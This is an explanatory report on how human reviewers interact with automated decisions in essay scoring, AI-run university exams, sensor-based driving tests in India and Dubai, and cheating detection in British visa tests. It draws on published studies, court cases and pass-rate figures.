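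A useful override rests on a specific fact that the software did not take into account and that bears on the decision. An examiner who overturns a fail because a child ran into the road has such a fact, but the candidate seeming sensible is not enough unless someone has shown that this predicts safe driving. An examiner who takes bribes also acts on something the software did not consider, but it has no bearing on how well the candidate drives, so her overrides would not be useful however inaccurate the software was.

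An override is also more likely to improve the decision if the reviewer can check the relevant fact. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* distinguishes diagnostic tasks, where the answer already exists, from predictions about what someone will do. For example, a reviewer with a clear video can diagnose whether a learner stopped at a red light. Judging whether he will drive safely for the next ten years requires a prediction, and experts have usually done no better than formulas at those. The screeners in Allegheny County were making a prediction, but the errors they corrected came from missing records they could look up.

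The staff had also learned to screen calls before the score existed. The researchers think this experience may have mattered, and they don't know whether staff trained with the score would have done as well.

Seniority is a poor way to choose reviewers, at least among the bail judges. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which judges did better, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. How often a judge overruled the algorithm didn't predict it either. However, managers who often overruled the hiring test made worse hires. To choose reviewers, an authority would have to check whether each examiner's overrides were right.

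More public scrutiny does not seem to be enough to improve overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the judges were following more recommendations without becoming noticeably better at deciding when to follow them.

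A reviewer's overrides may become more or less useful over time. She may get used to the machine and check less, or learn where it tends to fail and override it more skilfully. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose trials in which some people have the assistance throughout, some never have it, and others gain and lose it at different times. Comparing new users with people who have used the software for months would then show whether experience had made reviewers better or worse.

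## What happens when software and human examiners mark the same exam?

Examiners disagree with each other even when no software is involved. Some are stricter than others, and many let one strong feature of an essay raise their opinion of the rest. Bodies that run admissions or licensing tests therefore usually have at least two people mark each essay, and call in another if the marks are far apart. This is slow and expensive. In 2012, for example, more than 655,000 people took the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate schools, and wrote over 1.3 million essays (Zhang, 2013, *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*).

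The GRE belongs to ETS, an American testing organisation that also runs the TOEFL, a test of English. In 1999, ETS's e-rater became the first essay-scoring engine used in a large, high-stakes test, the GMAT, which is used for business school admissions. Most of the research on combining e-rater with human markers comes from ETS, so it is well informed but not independent.

### How an engine scores an essay

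An engine like e-rater predicts the mark a person would give. Its developers start with essays that people have already marked. For each essay, software measures features that tend to go with good or bad writing. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the features the current TOEFL engine uses, including the number of sentences, how common the words are, grammar and spelling errors, and similarity to the question. When the task is to write an email, the engine also counts polite expressions.

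The developers then fit a statistical model that predicts the human marks from these features. To score a new essay, the engine measures the same features and puts them into the model. In the version of e-rater that ETS used for the GRE, the model was a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁·(feature 1) + w₂·(feature 2) + …

The sum doesn't measure whether the argument makes sense or the facts are true. In an experiment that Zhang describes, people tried to fool an early version of e-rater. It gave the highest score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human markers gave the same essay the lowest possible score. ETS fixed that fault, but Zhang warned that candidates might still gain marks by using sophisticated words and long memorised passages.

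Human examiners also combine the features of an essay differently from software. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human markers seemed to apply conditional rules. For instance, an examiner might give an essay that ignores the question no more than 2, however fluent it is. When software scores an essay as a weighted sum of its features, fluency can make up for ignoring the question.

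A large language model doesn't need a set of marked essays from the same exam, because it receives the essay with some marking instructions and writes out a mark. But its marks can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared 171 combinations of models and settings on a practical computing exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked. The best combination was off by 1.64 marks out of 35 on average, while the two human markers differed from each other by 2.61. A university that chose one combination in advance should expect a larger error, because 1.64 was the best of 171 results.

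A short instruction to be a "strict grader" raised the average error to at least 8 marks for 14 of 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download), and three of them stopped marking altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused the harm, one of which told the model never to give partial credit. Training the models briefly on about 3,900 marked answers almost eliminated the problem.

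Language models can also mark too generously. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study in which the models' average marks were higher than the human ones in all but one case. The models tended to give weak essays higher marks than humans did, and strong essays lower marks. If the cut score is near the bottom of the scale, these errors will mostly produce false passes.

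### Averaging, checking and suggesting

There are three main ways to combine an engine's mark with an examiner's. Suppose an essay deserves 3 out of 6 and the cut score is 3.5. An examiner working alone would give it 3, but the engine gives it 4.

The simplest way to combine the two marks is to average them, which here gives 3.5 and a false pass. Zhang reports that TOEFL essay scores in 2013 combined e-rater's marks with human marks. A testing body can also weight the two marks differently, and call in another examiner when the marks are too far apart.

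For the GRE, ETS used the engine's mark only as a check score, meaning a machine score that decides whether a second human must mark the work. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument*, describe the procedure:

1. One person marks the essay.
2. Software compares her mark with the engine's. If there is no discrepancy, her mark stands.
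3. If there is a discrepancy, a second person marks the essay, and the final mark is the average of the two human marks.
4. If the two people differ by more than a point, another person marks it too.

Their summary doesn't say how large a discrepancy triggers a second reading, but the test-preparation company PowerScore put it at half a point. In the example, the examiner's 3 and the engine's 4 are a full point apart, so a second examiner reads the essay. If he also gives it 3, the final mark is 3 and the candidate fails, as she should. If he gives it 4, the final mark is 3.5. The engine's 4 doesn't count in either case.

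The third method is to show the examiner the engine's mark as a suggestion. An examiner who would have given 3 on her own might see the engine's 4 and settle on 3.5, a weight of advice of 0.5. This is the same result as averaging the two marks, but the file does not show her 3.

| Use of the engine's 4 | Final mark | Result at a cut score of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged with the examiner's 3 | 3.5 | False pass |
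| Check score, second examiner also gives 3 | 3 | Correct fail |
| Shown to the examiner, who moves halfway | 3.5 | False pass |

Examiners can't follow the engine's mark if it is hidden from them, as in other parallel marking. The check-score procedure still misses cases where the first examiner and the engine make the same mistake, because nobody rereads an essay when the two marks agree.

### What ETS found when the engine was biased

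ETS had a good reason to keep the engine's marks out of the final GRE score. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) compared average marks from e-rater and from people by gender, ethnicity and country. The averages were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher marks than people did. This puzzled Bridgeman and colleagues because the difference didn't appear for other Asian countries, or for Taiwan, where candidates speak the same language. Given Zhang's warning, memorised passages may explain it, but the comparison doesn't establish a cause.

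Averaging the human and software scores would have passed part of this difference directly into candidates' scores. Using the software score only as a check mostly means that ETS has to pay for more second readings.

Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested the procedure by deliberately biasing the engine to simulate training it on weaker candidates. The need for adjudication, in which further human marking settles a discrepancy, rose by 5% to 8%. But the final scores agreed more closely with those from all-human marking, because the biased engine disagreed with the first examiner more often and so more essays got a second human reading.

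In theory, the check score does not remove all of the bias. Suppose again that the engine gives 4 to an essay that deserves 3. If the examiner is too generous and also gives it 4, her mark matches the engine's and stands. If she is too strict and gives it 2, a second examiner reads the essay and will probably raise the average. So when an engine overrates a group, the procedure corrects more of the harsh human marks than the generous ones. The effect on the GRE was apparently small, since Ramineni and Williamson concluded that the check score had prevented the engine's group differences from having an adverse impact on candidates' scores.

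### What the GRE and TOEFL do now

These findings are about e-rater as it was more than ten years ago, and ETS now publishes less detail about how it marks GRE essays. ETS states in both *Interpreting Your GRE Scores* (2025) and *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, with the same wording, that the evaluation of an essay includes a score from e-rater. Its advice to candidates also refers to raters who evaluate the essays, so people and software both still seem to take part. The two documents don't explain how ETS combines their marks or whether it still uses the check-score procedure.

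The TOEFL has changed much more. The test-preparation site TOEFL Resources says that a person and an engine traditionally both scored every response. For the version introduced in January 2026, ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025) says that the AI engine scores the writing and speaking tasks, and that human marks are used to train and oversee it. Manna and colleagues say that people step in when the engine has difficulty or low confidence, and also review a random sample. They also write that more than one rater scores each candidate's responses, though this may apply only to the responses that people mark.

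In 2013, Zhang thought that automated essay scoring was not mature enough to provide the only score in a high-stakes test. Manna and colleagues offer some evidence that it has improved. In writing, the engine's marks correlated at 0.86 with the average of two human marks, while the two human marks correlated at 0.85 with each other. This comparison favours the engine, because an average of two marks is more stable than either mark alone. A third examiner as consistent as the first two would correlate at about 0.88 with their average. In speaking, the engine's correlation was 0.89, clearly below the 0.96 between people.

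A correlation also gives little information about whether the engine marks one group of candidates too high, as e-rater did with essays from mainland China. Under the check-score procedure, a person read every essay and could score it differently from the engine. In the new TOEFL, when the engine assigns a wrong score with high confidence, a person will see the response only if it happens to be in the sample.

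### When the second marker can see the first mark

Long before they used software, examining bodies had to decide whether a second marker should see the first mark. The second marker does not see it in blind double marking but does in seen double marking, where it may influence the second marker in the same way that a machine's suggestion may influence an examiner.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested both kinds of influence in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. The mark was always wrong by three points. Half the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the other half saw work with one, which deserved 2. A list showed which answers were right, so the teachers only had to count them before giving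 their own mark.

When the 5 was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' marks were still an average of 1.39 points from the correct 8. That is almost half of the original three-point error, even though the evidence against the 5 was on the same page. When the 5 was too generous, their marks were an average of 1.93 points from the correct mark, or nearly two thirds of the original error.

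The experiment had no blind group, so the visible mark may not explain all of this. Some teachers may have given marks for effort, or not marked in proportion to the number of correct answers. A direct test of the visible mark's effect would be to give the same script to other teachers with the first mark removed.

### Marks attributed to an AI

The AI label made a further difference when the 5 was too harsh, but no reliable difference when it was too generous. When it was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI were 1.59 points from the correct mark on average, compared with 1.39 for those who thought it came from a colleague. The first figure is about 14% larger. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% increase, which comes from a statistical model that adjusts for teachers' characteristics.

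An extra 0.2 or 0.3 points out of 10 is small compared with the error that teachers left in place regardless of who had supposedly made it. This fits the medical experiment in which wrong advice did about equal harm whether it came from an AI or a human expert. Still, small differences matter near a cut score, and this one hurts candidates because teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. A model instructed to be a "strict grader" could easily produce such marks.

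Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because they saw the AI as competent. This explanation is hard to accept because teachers in their study rated the human marker's ability higher than the AI's in both scenarios. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the mark they had just given.

Teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology deferred most to the AI's harsh marks, although some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. Examining bodies therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers recruited for their enthusiasm about technology will catch more of the AI's errors.

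Suggested marks can also make markers more accurate. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), novice and expert markers saw a language model's scores for essays. The study measured accuracy as agreement with reference marks, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The experts' accuracy was 0.71 on their own and 0.77 with the suggestions, while automated scoring alone reached 0.73. Novices also improved significantly. The analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest it is unusual for a person and a model together to do better than either alone, as the experts did here.

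The experts particularly valued the model's confidence scores, rating their helpfulness 4.8 out of 5. On some harder essays, the model alone scored only 0.55, and people using it scored higher. But the experts' improvement could have come just from accepting more of the good suggestions, without rejecting more of the wrong ones.

None of these experiments had examiners use suggested marks in an examination where the result counted. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes a randomised trial in a real economics course, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants who could accept or reject an AI's judgements. But the trial tested the feedback on students' drafts, not their marks.

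Two registered trials should fill some of the gaps, although neither has posted results. For *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and give a third of them no AI suggestion. They planned to make some of the suggestions wrong so they could measure separately how often teachers accept good advice and reject bad advice. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), 3,000 teachers were to mark a real handwritten script, some without AI and some with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh.

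It is also unclear how much time a suggested mark saves. Goulas and colleagues measured accuracy but not speed, and marking time is not a listed outcome of either registered trial, though teachers in the first are asked about their workload.

### An AI examination with appeals

In spring 2026, Bar-Ilan University in Israel used an AI to examine and grade a whole operating systems class of 247 students. No one reviewed the grades before they were recorded, but students could appeal to a person afterwards. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 546 sittings over three exercises.

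Students first wrote a program, with AI help allowed. They then had 16 minutes in an unattended room with cameras to type answers to three questions about specific lines of their code. A language model asked the questions, scored each answer and used the score to make the next question easier or harder. A second AI agent graded the code without access to the examination, and a third graded the answers from the transcript. The final grade, which students received by email the next day, was 75% the examination score and 25% the code score.

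The AI could also flag code that a student might not have written. These flags went to staff and did not affect the grade. Sarne and colleagues were willing to let an automated system grade students but thought it should not find anyone guilty of misconduct.

The paper does not claim to have validated the grades against human examiners. On the third exercise, examination scores correlated at 0.42 with students' average grades elsewhere in their degree, but almost not at all with their code scores. The examination therefore measured something related to academic ability, but these correlations don't show how many grades a competent human examiner would have changed.

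Appeals were the only human check on individual grades. Students had a week to appeal by email, and teaching assistants then read the transcript and the code. Twenty-one students made 23 appeals, out of 461 graded student-exercise pairs. The teaching assistants upheld 16, two of them only in part, and rejected seven. Eighteen appeals were only about the code score. The other five disputed the examination itself, and all succeeded. In one appeal, a switch between Hebrew and English had garbled the student's answer.

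Students with a good case were presumably more likely to appeal, so the 70% success rate probably overstates the share of all grades that were wrong. The low number of appeals is also poor evidence that the grading was accurate. Thirteen appeals, all on the third exercise, arose because the course staff had supplied a faulty file with the assignment. The AI took marks off students for the fault in 148 of its 216 code reviews, and at least 135 of the affected students did not appeal.

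Some students may not have realised that the mistake wasn't theirs, and others may not have thought it worth an email. The course later added 7 points, worth less than 2 points on the final grade, to every affected code score, whether or not the student had appealed. More students would probably have appealed if the error had made them fail. Even so, the error appeared in more than two thirds of the reviews, and at most 9% of the affected students appealed. A teaching assistant who read five randomly chosen reviews would almost certainly have seen the deduction, and could have recognised the mistake by checking the supplied file.

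Students disappointed with a grade could also ask to sit the examination again, and the teaching assistant reports granting every request. Fifty-four students did so, more than twice as many as appealed, and their examination scores rose by a median of 11 points between the first sitting and the last. Some of that rise would be expected by chance when people retake an exam after an unusually low score, and some students may have learned more in between. But others may have resat instead of appealing a grade that was wrongly low, and the appeal figures would not include those errors.

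## What happens when sensors decide a driving test?

Some licensing authorities in India and the United Arab Emirates have taken the examiner out of part or all of the driving test. The candidate drives a set course, usually on a closed track, while cameras and other sensors record the drive, and software decides from the recording whether the candidate passes. Nobody has to confirm the result before it takes effect, which removes the risk that an examiner will defer to a wrong result, but also the chance that she will correct it.

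### From sensor readings to a result

The system has to identify the driver. At Tiruchy West, a licensing office in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, each candidate gets a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, a chip that a nearby reader detects by radio, linked to their learner's licence. The ignition works only after their identity and data are checked. The New Indian Express' *Automated driving test track in Tiruchy nearing completion* reports that 26 cameras at different heights then monitor the car, while sensors along the track detect when it leaves the prescribed path. The system also counts how often the car touches a warning line and a fault line near the kerb.

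HAMS, a system from Microsoft's research arm, does most of this with a phone fixed to the windscreen. Nambi, Mehta and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *ALT*. The rear camera picks out features of the surroundings and a few flat markers placed around the track, and software combines these with data from the phone's motion sensors to reconstruct the car's path. The front camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, so the software can check whether she looked in the mirror during a lane change, which cameras on poles can't see.

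Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority introduced a new version of its Smart Test System in September 2026. It covers car tests on a closed course, known as yard tests. The system tracks the vehicle with an accuracy of up to two centimetres, according to *RTA implements new smart system for driving tests* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. It uses Real-Time Kinematic positioning, which corrects satellite signals using a fixed receiver at a known location. Cameras monitor the driver's mirror and blind-spot checks and hand position, and no human takes part in calculating the result.

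In all these systems, software compares the measurements with the rules of the test. For example, HAMS in Dehradun, northern India, checks whether the driver stopped mid-manoeuvre for longer than the rules permit or moved back and forth too many times to correct her position, according to Microsoft. Another rule determines which faults, or how many, result in a fail.

### Wrong readings and bad rules

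A competent candidate can fail because of a measurement error, where the sensors record a fault that never happened, or because of an error in the rule, where they correctly record something that shouldn't fail anyone.

Candidates and driving schools have complained about both the sensors and the track at Thoothukudi, another office in Tamil Nadu. ETV Bharat's *In The New Driving Track In Tamil Nadu's Thoothukudi, Only One Candidate* (2026) reports that some allege a car's shadow on the white line is enough to register a fail. If so, the sensors are recording touches that didn't happen. Driving schools also say the track is too narrow for any but small cars to get round easily. Better sensors wouldn't solve that problem, because a large car that fails there may really have touched the line.

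Measurement errors matter most near the line, just as marking errors matter most near a cut score. A system accurate to 2 cm can't reliably tell a wheel 1 cm inside the line from one 1 cm over it. The uncertainty in a wheel's position may be larger than 2 cm, because that figure presumably refers to the receiver on the car, and the software has to calculate each wheel's position from the receiver's. If its estimate of the car's direction is off by one degree, a wheel 2 metres from the receiver will appear about 3.5 cm from its true position. An authority can allow for these errors by counting a touch only when the wheel is clearly over the line.

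How much a touch should count is a separate decision. Under Emirati rules that take effect in January 2027, candidates need at least 75% of the marks, but Gulf News' *New UAE driving test rules from 2027* (2026) explains that touching a designated barrier or boundary can fail them whatever their score. This seems reasonable if the boundary represents a wall, but less so if it is much closer to the car than a real obstacle would be. Time limits raise the same problem. Sensors can time a drive almost perfectly, but the time doesn't show whether someone who needs 160 seconds is a worse driver than someone who needs 140.

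The type of error also determines whether a human reviewer can help. If a shadow caused the fail, an inspector who watches the video can see that the car never touched the line and overturn the result. If the track is too narrow, she will see the car touch the line. When her job is only to check the sensors, she will correctly confirm each fail, and competent drivers will still go without a licence. Someone who can change the track or the rule has to fix that.

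### Why authorities removed the examiner

Dubai says it uses sensors to make tests more consistent, while India uses them mainly because of corruption. A field experiment in Delhi shows how unreliable a driving test run by people can be. In *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006) followed 822 people who wanted a licence in 2004 and 2005. They offered a randomly chosen group a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a month's pay for those with jobs, for getting their licence within 31 days of their learner's licence. Another group got free driving lessons, and a comparison group got neither.

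Participants who got a licence had to take a surprise driving test. An accredited driving school ran it, and its testers did not know which group each participant was in. Anyone who couldn't answer basic questions, such as which pedal was the brake, failed without driving.

The bonus group were 28 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to get a licence, and got it 18 days sooner. But 69% of the people in the bonus group who got a licence failed the questions in the surprise test, compared with 61% in the comparison group and 11% in the lesson group. Knowing how to drive did not help people much in getting a licence. Among those who tried to get one, the lesson group were only about 5 points more likely to succeed than the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The version published the next year, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), concludes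 that the lessons did make people more likely to get a licence, so skill may have helped somewhat.

Most applicants paid an agent to deal with the officials for them, and only 12% of those who did took the official driving test. Among participants who started by taking the test, about 35% failed, and Bertrand and colleagues found that good and bad drivers failed at the same rate. They suggest that officials failed people arbitrarily so that more of them would pay. A pass from such an examiner provides almost no information about whether someone can drive, so even software that is right only slightly more often than chance would be an improvement.

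Bertrand and colleagues also sent actors to the agents with various stories. Agents offered to get a licence for every actor who claimed to have no time to learn to drive, and charged them no more than anyone else. But the agents were much more likely to turn away actors who had no proof of age or address. The researchers think this is because supervisors can check an official's paperwork afterwards, but not whether the applicant could drive.

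If that is right, much of the benefit of automation may come from the recording rather than the automated decision, because a supervisor can also use video to check a pass given by a human examiner. Recording prevents applicants from skipping the test only if the office cannot issue a licence without a record of it.

In *Rep By Its President S.Shanmugam vs The State Of Tamil Nadu*, Subramaniam (2018), a judge of the Madras High Court, rejected a petition by driving schools to stop an earlier electronic test in Tamil Nadu. He described the manual system as a source of corruption and accused driving schools of colluding with officials. He also ordered cameras in every licensing office in the state.

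### What Microsoft reports about its phone system

HAMS went into use at Dehradun in July 2019. Microsoft's *HAMS* reports more than 10,000 automated tests by February 2021, with an accuracy of 98%. Microsoft doesn't explain what it compared the results with, or whether the figure refers to whole tests or single manoeuvres. If 98% of test results were right, about 200 candidates in 10,000 got a wrong one. If the system instead judges each manoeuvre correctly 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and candidates must pass five manoeuvres, then a candidate who does everything right has almost a 10% chance of failing.

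A direct check would have the phone and several examiners assess the same drives, and use the video to settle disagreements. *Smartphone-based driver license testing* (Ghosh, Lingam and colleagues, 2019) announced an analysis comparing the phone's results with manual evaluation at an official track in India, but its abstract doesn't give the results.

Microsoft reports that 54% of candidates passed with HAMS, compared with more than 90% under the earlier manual test. It presents the fall as a sign of thoroughness, and cites a survey by the SaveLIFE Foundation, an Indian road-safety charity, in which 59% of respondents had got their licence without a test. Microsoft may well be right about the fall if Dehradun's examiners were like Delhi's, but rejecting two in five of the people who used to pass at random would also have lowered the rate from 90% to 54%. To show that HAMS fails the right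 people, researchers would have to give its candidates an independent driving test, as Bertrand and colleagues did in Delhi.

### Why the pass rates are hard to interpret

Newspapers have reported widely varying results from several other Indian offices. The figures for Nellore, in Andhra Pradesh, come from Deccan Chronicle's *High-Tech Driving Tests Leave Aspirants Stunned* (2026), which gives the pass rate for cars as 2.62%, although 150 passes out of 3,544 is 4.2%. The figures for Prayagraj, in the north, are sums of the daily counts in Hindustan Times' *Driving tests go hi-tech with automated centre in Prayagraj*.

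| Office | Period | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nellore, cars | January 2025 to January 2026 | 150 of 3,544 | 4.2% |
| Nellore, two-wheelers | January 2025 to January 2026 | 2,234 of 5,888 | 37.9% |
| Tiruchy West, cars | 8 to 25 June 2026 | 14 of 39 | 35.9% |
| Thoothukudi, cars | First month, from 8 June 2026 | 1 of 29 | 3.4% |
| Prayagraj, cars and two-wheelers together | First three days | 61 of 83 | 73.5% |

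Candidates in Prayagraj are not necessarily better drivers than those in Nellore. The Prayagraj figure includes two-wheelers, and in Nellore two-wheeler riders passed nine times as often as car drivers. The tests also differ, because candidates in Prayagraj start on a simulator before driving their own vehicle round the track.

Tiruchy West and Thoothukudi are easier to compare because both opened an H-shaped track on the same day, under the same pilot scheme, with a 150-second limit. Both samples are small, so the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 52% at Tiruchy West and from 1% to 17% at Thoothukudi. Even so, neither chance nor a difference in general driving skill between the towns is likely to explain the whole gap. Differences in the sensors, the tracks, the cars or the people who turned up seem more likely.

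The New Indian Express reports that 51 of the 90 candidates due to take the car test at Tiruchy West did not turn up. If all 90 had come, the pass rate could have been anywhere from 16% to 72%. Applications also fell from about 40 a day to about five. A transport official said that applicants who lacked confidence were registering in neighbouring districts where examiners still ran the test, which they can do by giving a driving school's address as their own. The candidates who remained may therefore have been better than average, though some competent drivers may also have left because they had a large car.

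This movement between offices also weakens the case for using automation to fight corruption. If applicants who fear the sensors can choose an examiner instead, those most willing to pay a bribe can still do so.

Too many car drivers took the test at Nellore for the 96% failure rate to be chance, but the cause is unclear. A local transport officer blames poor preparation. In Tamil Nadu, a consumer group quoted in DT Next's *Driving license test* blames the mismatch between what driving schools teach and what the automated tracks test. Narrow lanes or oversensitive sensors could produce the same result. It also isn't clear whether the 3,544 included repeat attempts. If so, more than 4.2% of people may have passed in the end.

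Testing people who can already drive would help to separate these explanations. Thoothukudi's officials did this once, after complaints from the public. They summoned an engineer from the company that had installed the sensors, and he drove there in his own car from the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh, then failed the test. This suggests that a driver capable of a long road journey can fail, though one attempt isn't enough to tell whether the cause was the sensors, the track or a careless moment. ETV Bharat also mentions a rumour that the only candidate who passed did so on a day when the sensors weren't working.

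A more useful check would be to have several dozen experienced drivers take the test track in ordinary cars while independent observers record every touch. If the observers' records differed from the sensors', the authority would know it had a measurement problem. If the records matched and half the drivers still failed, it would have to review the track and the rules.

### Appeals and the case in Madras

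Candidates have few ways to challenge an automated fail. At Dehradun they can watch the video of their drive, which Microsoft describes as evidence in case of a dispute, but neither of Microsoft's two accounts mentions an official who can change the result. In Nellore, the transport officer says sensors decide who passes or fails.

Dubai's new system lets learners replay their drive and see each error on a three-dimensional map, according to Khaleej Times' *Failed your driving test?* (2026). This could help a learner notice a wrongly recorded error, but she still needs someone to correct it. Learners who fail the separate road test can appeal for 320 dirhams (about $87), according to Husain's *How to appeal a failed road test result in Dubai*. A committee studies the video and can amend the result, and if it does, the learner gets her money back. The guide covers only road tests, so it is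 unclear whether learners can also appeal against an automated yard test. A committee that heard such appeals would also need the authority to set its threshold for overturning a fail.

The usual remedy is a retest, which candidates in Prayagraj can take after a week. A retest will often correct an occasional sensor error, but it helps much less when the rule itself is bad, because the candidate returns to the same track.

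Driving schools in Tamil Nadu went to court over the track used in automated driving tests. On 8 July 2026, Justice C. Saravanan of the Madras High Court told the transport department to suspend the H-track tests at all ten pilot offices and to reconsider widening the track's middle section, according to The New Indian Express' *Madurai Bench of Madras HC stays automated H-track driving tests*. After watching a video of the test, he observed that even a licensed driver in a government-owned car would have failed, and found "little or no scope for manoeuvring the vehicle" without touching the sensors.

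The schools' complaints alone would be weak evidence, because the schools were losing business to districts with manual tests and Subramaniam had accused similar schools of corruption eight years earlier. The video is better evidence because, according to the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar (2026), the government supplied it. Saravanan objected to a track on which a competent driver could hardly avoid touching the sensors. This is an error in the rule, and he did not dispute the sensors' accuracy.

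The order was interim, and the schools' association alleged that offices at first ignored it. Tiruchy West has since dropped the H-track and now tests car drivers only on a slope and in reverse parking, according to *H-track removed, yet licence aspirants face issues at West RTO* in The New Indian Express. An official there says more candidates are passing. This fits the judge's view that the track was at fault, but removing the hardest part of any test would raise the pass rate. The department plans to widen the H-track and bring it back. Saravanan had set another hearing for 6 August, but newspapers do not seem to have reported a final ruling.

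### Later crashes

The transport officer in Nellore said that the automated test would "certainly help reduce road accidents", but gave no accident figures. Microsoft's published figures for HAMS cover pass rates and accuracy, not crashes. A strict test plausibly keeps some dangerous drivers off the road and makes others take more lessons. But a test that fails nearly everyone may lead more people to drive without a licence.

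Because districts adopt automated tests at different times, researchers could compare crashes among new drivers in districts that switched early with those in districts that had not yet switched. They would have to classify people by permanent address, because those who fear the sensors take their test elsewhere. They would also have to include crashes by unlicensed drivers. Such a study could estimate the policy's overall effect on safety, but because of the selective labels problem it could not identify which individual fails were wrong.

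## What happens when software flags cheating and people review the flag?

A candidate who wrongly fails a driving test can usually take it again, but one wrongly found guilty of cheating may lose a university place, a career or a visa. Examining bodies that use software to look for cheating therefore often have a person decide whether the candidates it flags actually cheated. How well this protects honest candidates depends on how often the software flags them and how often reviewers confirm those flags.

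### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 people take an exam and 100 of them cheat, a base rate of 1%. If the software flags 90% of the cheaters and 10% of the 9,900 honest candidates, it flags 90 cheaters and 990 honest people, so only 90 of the 1,080 flags are correct.

If reviewers confirm 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, they find about 86 cheaters and 20 honest candidates guilty, so 19% of the people they find guilty are innocent. If they defer to the software a little more and confirm 10% of the false flags, they still reject nine false flags in ten, but they make 99 commission errors and 54% of the people they find guilty are innocent.

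The same calculation works with odds:

odds that a confirmed candidate cheated = odds before the flag × (share of cheaters flagged / share of honest candidates flagged) × (share of true flags confirmed / share of false flags confirmed)

With the better reviewers, the odds are 1/99 × 9 × 47.5, or about 4.3 to 1. The flag multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by nine, which brings them only to 1 to 11, so the reviewers have to supply most of the evidence. With the more deferential reviewers, the last factor falls to 9.5 and the odds are less than even.

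A base rate of 1% may be too low for some exams. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. The share who cheat in any one exam is presumably lower, but the table shows how much the base rate matters.

| Candidates who cheat | False flags confirmed | Cheaters found guilty | Honest candidates found guilty | Guilty findings that are wrong |
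|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 86 | 20 | 19% |
| 1% | 10% | 86 | 99 | 54% |
| 30% | 2% | 2,565 | 14 | 0.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 2,565 | 70 | 2.7% |

When many people cheat, any one accusation is much more likely to be right, but an honest candidate's risk of being found guilty doesn't change. With the more deferential reviewers, that risk is 1% whether 100 or 3,000 other people cheated.

### Voice recognition in British visa tests

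In February 2014, the BBC programme Panorama showed organised cheating in the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which many people took to get a British student visa. Stand-ins took the speaking test for the candidates, and invigilators read out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The test belonged to ETS, which also runs the GRE and TOEFL. ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice in tests taken under different names, which would suggest a professional stand-in.

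According to *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. Two trained listeners independently checked each flag. ETS reported that the listeners confirmed 33,735 matches and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729.

The listeners doubted 42% of the software's matches, so they clearly did not accept whatever it reported. However, they were independent only of each other, because both were checking a match that the software had already made. Two people who sound alike could fool the software and both listeners. The workload was also heavy. ETS added about 70 people to its 19 experienced staff, and if they shared the work equally, each made about 1,300 checks.

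ETS did not clear candidates simply because a listener doubted the flag. It looked at the overall pattern at each test centre and reclassified some results to fit it. It declared 33,663 British tests "invalid", meaning it saw clear evidence of cheating, and 22,476 "questionable". It cleared 2,222. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, revoked the visas of people with invalid results where it could identify them. People with questionable results had to retake a test and attend an interview to extend their visas.

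The Home Office could not tell the auditors how many results ETS had reclassified. ETS's lists seem to contain 462 more invalid results than the listeners had confirmed, but this is a net figure, so ETS may have reclassified many more, in both directions. There is a statistical case for using the pattern at a centre, because a doubtful match is more likely to be right where nearly everyone used a stand-in. But an honest candidate's result could then become invalid because of what other people did at the same centre.

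### How many of the accused were innocent?

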